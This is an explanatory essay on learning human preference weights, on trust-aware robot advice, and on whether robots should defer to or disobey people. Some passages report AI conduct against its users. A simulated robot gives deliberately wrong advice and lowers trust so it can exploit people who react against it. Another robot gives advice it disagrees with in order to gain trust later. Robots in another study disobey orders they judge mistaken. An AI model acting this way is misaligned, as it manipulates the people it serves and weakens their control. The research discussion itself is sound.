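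A perfectly rational person's choices reveal only the region that contains their weights, such as 0.667 to 0.833 in the three-site mission. If the choices are noisy, how often the person makes each one can narrow this down. With κ = 1, a soldier with w = 0.68 uses the armour at the site with p = 0.5 about 55 percent of the time, and one with w = 0.82 about 91 percent of the time. This is why *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes experts who never make mistakes. The extra precision is reliable only to the extent that the model of the noise is accurate.

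Observing the human in more situations is a safer way to narrow the region. For example, a fourth site with p = 0.45 would split the region at w = 0.69. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites evidence that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

Without an agreed list of cost features, many more reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose every place on a map has a score, and each step adds the change in score to a traveller's reward. Every route between the same two places then adds the same total, so the traveller's choices stay the same. The general version of this change, which also allows for discounting, is called potential shaping. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), even complete knowledge of a noisily rational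 person's behaviour cannot rule out such changes to the reward. Agreeing on a short list of features, such as health and time, removes most of this ambiguity because the robot then considers only weighted sums of them.

The most serious difficulty is that the robot can mistake a human's errors for preferences. A soldier might use the armour whenever a threat is more likely than not, because that rule is easy to remember. The soldier's threshold is then 0.5, so the robot will infer a w of about 0.67 whatever the soldier cares about. Similarly, in the speed-setting example, a human who ignores the robot pushes 0.5. A robot that assumes a Nash equilibrium will conclude that the human's weight on delay is 0.67, when it is 1. A soldier who doubts the drone's reading can also seem to have different weights.

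*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but this may not be the person's real one. If the wrong model fits the choices well, more data will not reveal the mistake.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely right. For instance, people tend to discount the future more steeply at first than later and to treat risky options differently from certain ones, while most learning methods assume they do neither. Skalse and Abate argue that the important question is therefore whether small errors in the model cause small or large errors in the inferred reward. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong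 models led to large errors, though better models reduced them.

Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a learner cannot infer both the weights and the model of behaviour if it sees only behaviour and prefers simple explanations, because degenerate explanations will always be available. For example, reversing the sign of κ and of every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the same choices fit a soldier who wants to lose health and time but keeps choosing badly. Nobody would believe this about a real soldier, but only because of prior knowledge about people that cannot be inferred from the choices.

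Most methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that even many methods that allow for human error make this assumption. A soldier on a first mission may skip the armour until the first injury and then use it at every doubtful site. The soldier's weight on health may have been 0.7 all along, but a robot that trusts every choice equally will average the early mistakes into its estimate.

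## Robots that keep their weights and robots that adopt the human's

A recommender that has estimated the soldier's weights can use them to predict whether the soldier will take its advice, to choose the advice, or for both purposes. Bhat, Shi and colleagues compared three strategies:

| Strategy | Weights for predicting the soldier | Weights for choosing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-learner | The robot's own | The robot's own |
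| Non-adaptive learner | Learned from the soldier | The robot's own |
| Adaptive learner | Learned from the soldier | Learned from the soldier |

Suppose the robot's w is 0.6, the soldier's is 0.7 and the threat probability is 0.55. Leaving aside any effect on trust, the non-learner advises entering at once and expects the soldier to agree. The non-adaptive learner, once it has learned the soldier's weight, gives the same advice but expects the soldier to disagree, while the adaptive learner advises using the armour.

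### How trust rises and falls

To predict whether the soldier will comply, the robot needs a forecast of trust. In the model, trust follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters, α and β. Average trust is α/(α + β). Good advice raises α and bad advice raises β:

α = α₀ + v_s × number of successes

β = β₀ + v_f × number of failures

The starting values α₀ and β₀ describe how trusting a person is at first, and v_s and v_f describe how strongly successes and failures affect that person's trust. Suppose α₀ and β₀ are both 2, v_s is 1 and v_f is 2. Trust starts at 0.50. One success would raise it to 0.60, while one failure would lower it to 0.33. After 20 successes trust is 0.92, and a failure then lowers it only to 0.85. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, chose the Beta model because it reproduces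 two known features of trust: failures affect it more than successes do, and it becomes steadier with experience.

Advice succeeds if, once the soldier knows whether there was a threat, it turns out at least as well as the alternative by the soldier's weights. This test uses the actual outcome, not the odds, so most differences in the weights don't affect the result. With 10 units of health or time at stake, any soldier with w above 0.5 would rather lose the time than be hurt. Advice to use the armour succeeds if there was a threat and fails if there wasn't, whether w is 0.55 or 0.95. For a soldier with w below 0.5, the delay is worse than an injury, so advice to enter at once always succeeds.

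A robot that copies a very cautious soldier's weights exactly can therefore earn less trust than a bolder robot. To win the trust of soldiers with w above 0.5, a robot should advise the armour whenever p is above 0.5, as an agent with w = 2/3 would. A soldier with w = 0.9 has a threshold of 0.11 and so wants the armour at a site with p = 0.2. But there will be no threat four times out of five, and the advice will then count as a failure.

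The model also treats all failures alike, but Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, found that the cause of a failure affects how trust recovers. Participants in a simulated military mission followed a human or robotic partner that was supposed to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the failure as a detection error restored people's belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a choice restored only their belief in its ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners. If soldiers react similarly, a robot that openly gives time more weight than they do will lose trust that later successes may not restore as easily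 as the Beta model predicts.

### Planning with trust as the state

Today's advice affects tomorrow's trust, so the robot has to plan ahead. Bhat and colleagues do this with value iteration, which works backwards from the last site. Written with costs, the value of giving advice a at site i when trust is t is

Q_i(t, a) = expected cost at site i + γ × expected value of V_{i+1}(t′)

where t′ is trust after the site, γ discounts later costs, and V_{i+1}(t′) is the lowest expected cost from the next site onward. At the last site there is no future to consider, so the robot gives whatever advice has the lowest immediate cost. The costs use the weights with which the robot chooses its advice. The probabilities, of the soldier complying and of trust rising, use the weights it attributes to the soldier.

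A mission with two sites shows how this can change the advice. The robot has w = 0.5, the soldier has w = 0.7, trust starts at 0.5, and the trust parameters are those used above. The first site has p = 0.9 and the second has p = 0.55. By its own weights, the robot would like the soldier to enter both without armour. With no discounting and a rationality coefficient of 1, a non-adaptive learner that knows the soldier's weight faces these costs:

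| Advice at the first site | Cost at first site | Expected trust afterwards | Cost at second site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | 4.74 | 0.36 | 3.76 | 8.50 |
| Use the armour | 4.99 | 0.57 | 3.42 | 8.41 |

The robot does better to recommend the armour at the first site, even though its own weights favour going without it, because the soldier will then be more likely to follow its advice to enter the second site unprotected. A robot that does not learn the soldier's weights would recommend entering both sites unprotected. It assumes that the soldier also has w = 0.5 and would count an injury as no worse than the delay, so it does not expect its advice to reduce the soldier's trust.

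In most models, people who distrust a robot ignore its advice. Guo and colleagues also simulated people who do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends. With such people, the robot's best plan was to give deliberately wrong advice when trust was low, and even to lower trust so it could exploit the reaction. Adding a bonus for gaining trust, larger early in the mission than later, corrected this with little loss in team performance.

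Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that their own model of the soldier needs no such bonus as long as the human's and robot's values are aligned. In the two-site example the values are not aligned, and the robot gives advice it disagrees with so that the soldier will believe it later. This is milder than reverse psychology, but a soldier might still object.

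Planning around trust can also help a team. In a 2018 experiment with a real robot arm, reported in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, people could step in whenever they did not trust the robot with an object. A robot that planned ahead moved plastic bottles first and moved the fragile glass only after people had seen the robot succeed. People intervened 71 percent less often on the glass with this robot than with one that planned only one step at a time. They never intervened when it moved a can, and the team earned more reward.

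### What the simulation predicts

Bhat and colleagues simulated many pairings of human and robot weights. Each site had a threat with a fixed probability d. The drone's reading usually fell near 0.9 if there was a threat and near 0.1 if there wasn't. The simulated soldiers followed the trust model, with parameters taken from people in an earlier study.

Trust at the end of the mission was low when a cautious human worked with a risk-taking robot or when a risk-taking human worked with a cautious robot. The effect was small at d = 0.3 and large at d = 0.7. When the human's and robot's weights roughly matched, trust rose over the mission at both values of d.

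The definition of success explains most of this. If a soldier has w above 0.5 and the robot always advises entering at once, the advice succeeds at 70 percent of sites when d = 0.3 and at only 30 percent when d = 0.7. If each failure counts twice as much as a success, trust settles at about 0.54 in the safer town and 0.18 in the more dangerous one. The soldier and the robot disagree about the weights equally in both towns, but the soldier rarely has reason to notice it in the safer one.

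In another set of simulations, an adaptive robot started with a uniform belief about w, and a fixed robot kept w at 0.5, the mean of that belief. The fixed robot's advice to enter unprotected suited every human with w at or below 0.5, and these humans trusted the fixed robot as much as the adaptive one. Humans with w above 0.5 lost trust in the fixed robot because of this advice, especially when threats were common, but their trust in the adaptive robot stayed high.

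When both partners were extremely cautious, trust was generally very low even though their weights agreed. Bhat and colleagues explain that the robot maximises expected reward, whereas the human judges it by what actually happened. If both want the armour everywhere and only 30 percent of sites hold a threat, the advice looks wasteful at the other 70 percent. They conclude that complete alignment may not always be best and suggest seeking a middle ground.

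That conclusion depends heavily on how the simulated soldiers judge advice. The cautious advice was right by their own weights, and they distrusted it only because they judged it with hindsight. A bolder robot would earn more of their trust by giving them worse advice. Real people may well judge advice by its results, but the simulation cannot confirm this because it is built on that assumption.

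### Two experiments with students

Bhat, Shi and colleagues then tested the three strategies on people, who played the soldier in a 3D video game. Each participant completed three missions, one with each strategy, in a balanced order. Each mission had 40 sites and a 25-minute limit. In the version that Bhat and colleagues describe, 23 of the sites held threats. At each site, participants saw the drone's reading, the average search time with and without the armour, and the recommendation. The clock stopped while they rated their trust.

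The two experiments differed in the robot's starting belief about the human's weights. The first, with 30 students, used the informed prior calculated from earlier players' choices. The second, with 24 students, used a uniform prior, which treats every weight as equally likely.

| Measure (average) | Informed: non-learner | Informed: non-adaptive | Informed: adaptive | Uniform: non-learner | Uniform: non-adaptive | Uniform: adaptive |
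|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0–1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Agreements, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
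| Workload (0–100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance (0–100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the informed prior, the strategies were almost indistinguishable. The only significant difference was that people intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that even the adaptive learner's small adjustments may have made it less predictable. That is plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance. With seven independent measures, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent level would be about 30 percent.

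With the uniform prior, the adaptive learner did significantly better on trust, agreement and reliance. People also felt less frustrated with it and thought they had performed better. The non-adaptive learner did barely better than the non-learner, so learning people's weights helped little unless the robot also acted on them.

The 2023 paper, a study of 12 engineering students, had already reported higher trust in the adaptive learner with a uniform prior. The researchers were still collecting data then, so the 24 students may include those 12. The user study that Bhat and colleagues published alongside their simulation also appears to have the same 24 participants, and its results are identical. These publications therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

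### What the adaptive robot was competing against

According to the 2023 paper, the uniform prior that started the learning process also set the weights of the robots that did not adapt, at its average of 0.5. The second experiment therefore compared the adaptive learner with robots whose weights nobody had chosen for the task. In the simulation's units, a robot with w = 0.5 never prefers the armour. If the experiment used comparable units, participants who mostly wanted to protect the soldier's health were getting advice from a robot strongly biased towards risk, in a town where more than half the sites held a threat.

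The first experiment is a better test of a robot that keeps sensible weights. Average trust in the non-learner was 0.73 with the informed prior, higher than the 0.65 for the adaptive learner with a uniform prior in the second experiment. The two experiments used different groups of students, so the comparison only suggests that good weights matter more than where they come from. Adaptation protected the robot against poor starting weights, as average trust fell by only 0.07 between the experiments for the adaptive learner, compared with 0.31 for the non-learner.

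The informed prior was probably unusually good because it came from people much like the participants playing the same game. Bhat, Shi and colleagues note that a more varied population would be harder to describe with one average. In a hospital, where patients differ widely in how much pain they will accept, a robot with average weights could suit very few of them. If so, the first experiment's null result would not apply there.

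Neither experiment tested a robot that had a good reason to keep different weights, such as a commander's deadline, and explained it. People might trust such a robot more than one that seemed reckless, or they might react to it as participants in Kox and colleagues' study reacted to a partner that put the mission first.

### Why performance did not improve

The University of Michigan's press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, said that both trust and team performance improved when the robot adapted. The paper supports the claim about trust for the uniform prior, but not the claim about performance. Performance with the adaptive learner was 5.6 points lower than with the non-learner in the first experiment and 5.7 points higher in the second, and neither difference was significant. Scores varied between people with standard deviations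 of 14 to 20 points, so these experiments could easily have missed a real effect of about 6 points in either direction.

Bhat and colleagues offer a good reason to expect little effect, which is that participants could usually decide for themselves from the drone's reading and the search times. They therefore acted in much the same way whatever the robot recommended. The adaptive learner's recommendations came to match their choices, which raised agreement and probably trust. But a robot that recommends what people already plan to do can be pleasant to work with even if it isn't useful.

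The drone's readings may also have made precise alignment unnecessary. If they clustered near 0.1 and 0.9, as in the simulation, a soldier with a threshold of 0.25 and one with a threshold of 0.75 would agree at most sites. In the simulation's units, those thresholds correspond to weights of 0.80 and 0.57. Including more sites with readings near 0.5 would make for a much better test of the effect of moderate disagreement.

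The measure of performance has limits of its own. Before each mission, participants moved a slider between saving health and saving time. The score used that stated weight, ŵ:

performance = ŵ × percentage of health left + (1 − ŵ) × percentage of time left

A participant with ŵ = 0.7 who finished with 60 percent of health and 30 percent of time would score 51. If the soldier starts with 100 points of health, an injury takes away 5 percent of health, while using the armour takes about 1 percent of the time. A participant who set the slider in the middle would therefore score best by using the armour whenever p was above 0.2, though probably few participants meant this when they moved the slider. The score also measures success only by the participant's own stated preference, so it would not show whether a mission had gone worse by a commander's weights, or whether adopting the soldier's weights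 is right as well as popular.

The task was simple, which made learning easier. With two cost features, the robot had to learn only one number, and with two actions, participants could easily see whether the other choice would have been better. With ten options, a person might be satisfied with advice that was merely good enough, but the trust model does not account for this. The algorithm also assumes that preferences stay the same throughout a mission. The press release gives a counterexample, a soldier who takes more risks when time is running out, and Bhat planned to drop the assumption next.

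Higher trust is not always an improvement. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the scenario with the most trust, which involved an unreliable robot, had the worst performance, while the most productive scenario had the least trust. Although the teams were simulated, the results show why it would help to measure whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. The Michigan experiments counted how often people agreed with the robot, without separating good advice from bad.

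### Teams that depend more on the robot

Few other researchers have tested alignment by having people work with an aligned robot and a misaligned one. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes only two studies in which people explored or interacted with a system in a way that was relevant to alignment, and one of those was mainly about trust. Recent follow-up studies test related questions but do not repeat the search mission.

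In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, a simulated agent that adapted to its partner's unknown attitude to risk coordinated better than one that assumed the partner was perfectly rational. A related abstract in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that, in trials with simulated and real people, teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks when the robot had the wrong model of its partner, for example treating a cautious person as a risk-seeker. The mismatch also pushed teams away from what their human members wanted, as teams with a cautious human took more risks and teams with a risk-seeking human took fewer.

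These performance losses contrast with the null result in the search mission. A likely reason is that partners who must coordinate cannot ignore each other, whereas a soldier can ignore a recommender and still do well. The robot here also misjudged its partner, while the recommender knowingly kept different weights. The abstract's conclusion about trust rests partly on the argument that poor performance would damage trust, so it is weaker than the conclusion about performance.

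Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, cite the Michigan work as a reason to expect people to rely more on a robot that shares their values. Seventeen students and researchers chose keywords for sets of images, heard the opinions of two robotic heads, and could then change their answers. Between rounds, the robots described other pictures. One related each picture to human experience, such as the comfort of being cared for, while the other commented on things like the colours. Participants could tell which robot was meant to be aware of values. They looked at it more and rated it as more loyal, but they did not clearly follow it more often. When both robots disagreed with them, participants changed their answers about a quarter of the time.

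This is consistent with the Michigan result, because the value-aware robot talked about values in general but never learned or adopted the participant's own. Its opinions on the keywords were no closer to the participant's than the other robot's were. The study suggests that sounding considerate is not enough to change whose advice people take.

### Cars that adapt their driving style

Automated driving is a natural place to test robots that adopt the human's weights, because passengers notice speed, braking and following distance. Bhat and colleagues cite a study by Natarajan and colleagues in which people trusted automated cars more when the cars continuously adapted to their preferences. However, drivers often want a car to drive differently from how they drive.

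*From Manual to Automated Driving* (Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) let drivers choose among three following distances for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead. They generally chose a larger gap than they kept when driving manually, though this depended on their driving style. Experience with the system increased their trust in automated vehicles, but they felt less safe when the gap did not match their preference. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, both careful and aggressive drivers trusted careful automated cars more than aggressive ones.

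In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) had fourteen people drive along a motorway in a simulator, then adjust an automated car until they were comfortable with it. The automated car drove more slowly and smoothly than the participants had, stayed closer to the centre of the lane and left larger gaps. Some of this difference may come from the controller rather than people's preferences, since a computer can easily hold the centre of a lane and participants could not adjust lane position. The larger gaps are stronger evidence of what people prefer, because participants could choose them and Saljoqi and colleagues found the same preference.

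A car that inferred its owner's weights from the owner's driving and adopted them would therefore often drive more aggressively than the owner would like. The search mission avoids this problem because the soldier and the recommender choose between the same two actions, and the soldier bears the consequences either way. In a car, the owner gives up control to the machine, and people may accept a risk under their own control that they would not accept from a machine. The car would do better to learn from people's reactions to its driving, or from the settings they choose for it.

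Even adapting to the preferred style may not be the best approach. In *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?* (Lee, Dong and colleagues, 2023), 36 people supervised a partly automated car that adapted to their trust, adapted to their preferred driving style, or kept a fixed style. Participants preferred the version that adapted to their trust, and took over from it less often than from either of the others. They also trusted the car more, and accepted more aggressive driving, in events involving pedestrians than in events involving other traffic, so weights learned in one kind of event could be wrong in another.

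## Whether the human's weights should prevail

People may trust a robot more when it adopts their weights, but that does not show that it should. The argument for full deference runs as follows:

1. The costs fall on the human.
2. The human is the best judge of how to weigh them.
3. The human's choices reveal those weights.
4. Therefore, the robot should adopt the human's weights.

All three premises nearly hold when someone alone in an electric wheelchair accepts a bumpier ride to arrive sooner. They hold less well in most settings where robots work.

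### A passenger's hurry and a pedestrian's risk

Suppose a passenger in a self-driving taxi is late. Driving faster would save two minutes and add a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a pedestrian. The passenger values time at 30 dollars an hour, so the two minutes are worth 1 dollar. The US Department of Transportation's 2020 value for a statistical life is 11.6 million dollars. At that value the extra risk costs 1.16 dollars, so the taxi should not speed up. But a passenger who gives a stranger's life half that value counts the risk as 58 cents and wants the taxi to hurry. If the taxi adopts this passenger's weights, the pedestrian bears a risk without saving time or having a say in the decision.

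Carmakers already let drivers make choices of this kind. In October 2025, Tesla added a mode called Mad Max to its driver assistance system. According to the release note, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, the mode drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing HURRY setting. The US road safety regulator asked Tesla for information about the mode (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*). Waymo's robotaxis drive far less aggressively, but Fast Company (2025) argues that Waymo also has a reason to make them more assertive, because its paying passengers are used to breaking traffic laws when they drive themselves.

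Other road users have reason to worry about this. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes tests by a Belgian road safety group around Brussels. Tesla's system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and tried to pass cyclists where passing was illegal.

A defender of deference can reply that the robot should adopt the human's weights only for costs that the human bears. The passenger would decide how to trade a smooth ride against a quick one, and the law would decide how much pedestrians' safety matters. But a weight means something only in relation to other weights, so this division doesn't settle how many minutes a given risk is worth, which is what they disagree about. Using the official value of a life for everyone is also awkward. A passenger whose time is worth 60 dollars an hour would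 gain 2 dollars by hurrying, so the taxi would endanger pedestrians for this passenger but not for a poorer one.

A speed limit avoids the problem by capping the risk, however much the passenger wants to hurry. Below the cap, the robot can follow the passenger's weights. This keeps much of the argument for deference, but the passenger no longer has the final say on everything.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. They would let users overrule a machine's refusal when only the users themselves are in danger, but not when the danger is to people nearby, who cannot consent to the risk. They are more permissive about illegal actions, which they would generally let a user force if the user understands the violation and accepts liability for it. In one of their examples, a passenger forces a robot taxi to make an illegal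 U-turn to reach a hospital sooner. This seems reasonable on an empty street. If somebody is crossing, though, liability only determines who pays afterwards, so the rule about endangering others should take priority.

The premise that the costs fall on the human is only partly true, even in the search mission. The soldier suffers any injury, but a delay may mostly harm other troops or residents waiting to go home. The soldier knows best how bad an injury would be, and a commander may know best how bad a delay would be. Neither kind of knowledge is enough to set w, which fixes the rate of exchange between injury and delay.

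### A patient who wants to avoid pain

Suppose a rehabilitation robot offers a patient an exercise that, by the patient's own estimate, causes 6 units of pain during the session and adds strength worth 10 units a month later. Like many people, the patient gives extra weight to the present, counting anything after the current day at half its value. The evening before the session, the pain and the benefit are both in the future, so the patient compares 3 with 5 and wants to do the exercise. During the session, only the benefit is halved, so the patient compares 6 with 5 and wants to stop.

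A robot that defers to the patient must therefore choose between the patient's weights on two different days. This seriously challenges the premise that the human is the best judge, because the patient's weights change overnight. If the robot always gives in during the session, the patient may never get stronger, and would regret that the next evening.

But the example doesn't show that anyone else's weights are better. A therapist knows more than the patient about how much strength an exercise will add. If the patient expects a benefit of 4 units and the therapist expects 10, the therapist should explain why. But knowing an exercise's effects isn't enough to know how much pain a stronger arm is worth to this patient, and the robot's designer knows even less about that than the therapist does.

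The patient could settle the matter in advance, for example by telling the robot to encourage them twice and then stop. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives a general reason for such arrangements. It analyses a robot designed to increase people's ability to reach their goals, and finds that the robot would make binding commitments when possible, because people plan better when they know how a robot will react.

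The evening's plan should not bind the patient completely, because the patient learns during the session how much the exercise hurts. If the pain turns out to be 12 units instead of 6, stopping is also right under the evening's weights, since half of 12 is more than 5. The robot cannot tell from a request to stop whether the exercise hurts more than expected or the patient is just giving more weight to the present. It would have to ask how bad the pain is and take the answer seriously.

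Asking for confirmation helps with a different problem, accidental mistakes. In a simple model in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot that values people's future power asks twice before obeying someone who errs 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, a mistaken order followed by two mistaken confirmations occurs once in 1,000 times. But a patient who wants to avoid pain now will probably give the same answer all three times.

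Slavkovik and colleagues would let the rehabilitation patient make the final decision. They argue that people should be able to overrule a robot's refusal meant to protect them, and give the example of a surgeon who considers a risky approach necessary when a medical robot does not. The surgeon is a weaker example than the rehabilitation patient because the person being operated on bears most of the risk.

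### Obeying orders or serving preferences

People make mistakes, so their choices may not accurately reveal their weights. A robot that treats every order as a perfect expression of the human's weights will copy those mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask when a robot would do better to disobey.

In Milli and colleagues' model, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human and the robot share a reward whose weights only the human knows. At each step the human gives an order, which may be a mistake. The robot updates its estimate of the weights and decides whether to obey. Its obedience is the probability that it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage is how much more reward it earns on average than it would by always obeying.

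Suppose the soldier can order the armoured robot in or keep it back, and the recommender carries out the order. At a site with p = 0.55, a soldier with w = 0.7 and a rationality coefficient of 1 orders the robot in about 70 percent of the time. In the other 30 percent of cases, the soldier's cost is 0.85 higher than if the robot had gone in. A recommender that made the decision itself using the soldier's weight would always send the robot in, which would reduce the soldier's cost by about 0.25 per site on average.

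Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, provided its model of the human is correct and each decision is independent of the next. Obeying is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when it expects something better. It is completely obedient only if the human is perfectly rational. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots gained more in the long run from disobeying when people were more erratic, but took longer to learn those people's weights.

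A robot that disobeys an order because it thinks the order doesn't serve the human's weights is still deferring to those weights, not applying its own. The objection therefore refutes the case for blind obedience, but not the conclusion that the human's weights should prevail. The human's choices don't all have to be right, as long as together they reveal those weights.

The result depends heavily on the robot's list of features. Suppose the armoured robot also damages people's houses, and the soldier counts the damage as 2 units. At p = 0.55, the armour now costs 3 + 2 = 5 and entering costs 3.85, so the soldier is right to order the armour kept back. A robot whose list includes health and time but not houses treats the order as a mistake and sends the armour anyway, at an extra cost of 1.15. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed too rarely and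 could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first, but eventually gained the full advantage over blind obedience.

How the robot estimates the human's weights also matters. A maximum likelihood estimate uses whatever weights make the observed orders most probable, without any prior belief. A robot using it carries out the human's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one. Misjudging how rational the human is doesn't change what the robot does, because the estimated weights grow or shrink to compensate. The weights in the search mission can't compensate this way because they must sum to 1.

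Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether any weights could explain each order on its own. If it finds too many that no weights explain, it keeps obeying. This worked in their simulations, but it would fail in the search mission, where one of the two options is better for health and the other for time. Whichever option the human orders, some weights can explain it, so the robot would never notice that it had left out the houses. Their advice to err on the side of obedience until models improve is especially sensible for such simple choices.

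### When a misaligned assistant helps

An assistant that only narrows the options can sometimes help more with the wrong preferences than with the right ones. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who is choosing among three routes. She truly prefers x₁ to x₂ and x₂ to x₃, but 10 percent of the time she mistakenly ranks x₂ first. Only x₁ has any value to her, and she takes it 90 percent of the time when she chooses alone.

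An aligned assistant that shows her two routes will show x₁ and x₂. It leaves out only the route she would never have chosen, so she still makes the right choice 90 percent of the time. A misaligned assistant that shows her x₁ and x₃ leaves out the route that tempts her, so she always makes the right choice.

The misaligned assistant helps because its mistakes are easy for Alice to reject. Song and colleagues work out when this holds by comparing two assistants whose rankings are identical except that two options are swapped. Some of their results assume that the person's mistakes follow a standard model in which each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely.

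| What the misaligned assistant does | Effect on the person |
|---|---|
| Ranks the person's favourite below a worse option | Harmful |
| Swaps two options that are both nearly the best | Harmful |
| Swaps two lesser options, when the person chooses very erratically | Usually harmful |
| Swaps two lesser options that are far apart in the person's ranking, when another option is much more valuable and the person is fairly accurate | Helpful |
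| Swaps two options that are both of least value to the person | Helpful |

When only one option has value, the best assistant ranks the person's favourite first and the rest in reverse order. This requires knowing the favourite, and an assistant that knew it for certain could just choose it, so the result is more useful when one assistant serves people with different favourites. If each person values only their favourite and at least one option is nobody's favourite, showing exactly the options that are somebody's favourite helps everyone.

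Other menus can leave some people worse off than if they had chosen alone. If 99 percent of users have one set of preferences and 1 percent have very different ones, the menu with the greatest total benefit may serve only the majority. Song and colleagues also simulated menus using about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi. Once the simulated diners chose accurately enough, further accuracy reduced the share who gained from any one menu. Misalignment is therefore least likely to help people who already know what they want and can recognise it.

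### Advisers that are misaligned in different ways

Several misaligned advisers can together do as much for a person as one aligned adviser. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Every system values good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Since each drug has one maker, the biases cancel out when all the makers take part, and the average of the systems' utilities matches the doctor's. (Utility here is a score for outcomes, with higher numbers being better.)

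The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities comes close to the person's. For every action a and every state of the world y,

|v₁U₁(a, y) + … + vₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is the person's utility, U₁ to Uₖ are the advisers' utilities, the numbers v₁ to vₖ are non-negative and sum to 1, and c is any constant. Under further conditions, the person's expected utility in every Nash equilibrium among the advisers is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide.

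Each adviser must commit in advance to a way of answering, and the person must know these commitments and make the best use of them. In addition, either a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the person which action is best, or the person must evaluate all the advisers and use only the best one. Collina and colleagues also prove a version for people who choose less than perfectly, with a larger allowance for error.

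Suppose a soldier with w = 0.7 cannot see the drone's readings and relies on two recommenders that can, one with w = 0.6 and the other with w = 0.9. Two-thirds of the first weight plus one-third of the second is exactly 0.7, so ε is zero. If the recommenders hid information and this raised the soldier's average cost, the same mixture of their costs would rise too. At least one of them would then lower its cost by revealing the readings, so hiding them cannot be an equilibrium.

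The advisers' weights have to lie on both sides of the human's. With weights of 0.5 and 0.6, the closest average is 0.6. Using it puts the estimate of the soldier's total off by up to 1 unit per site, so the guarantee allows a loss of 2. The guarantee is worthless here, because a soldier who just obeyed a robot with w = 0.6 would never lose more than about 1.67 at a site. If every company builds its systems to favour speed, having more companies will not help much.

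In experiments with movie ratings, Collina and colleagues created 100 AI raters by varying a prompt. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted combination had about 71 to 75 percent less error than the best single rater. The simple average did worse than the best single rater, so the choice of weights matters. These results show that a good combination can exist, but not that real companies would reach the equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that finding it may be computationally hard and that people may not draw the right conclusions from what the advisers tell them.

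### Advising, acting and overriding

A robot may have the power to advise by its own weights, to act on them unless the human steps in, or to override the human's decision. In the search mission Bhat and colleagues describe, the recommender can only advise. Tesla's supervised driving system can act, but RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control. A guide dog can override its handler's decision. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) distinguishes between a dog that refuses to cross in front of a car and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle. The second dog has more power because it controls the handler's movement as well as its own.

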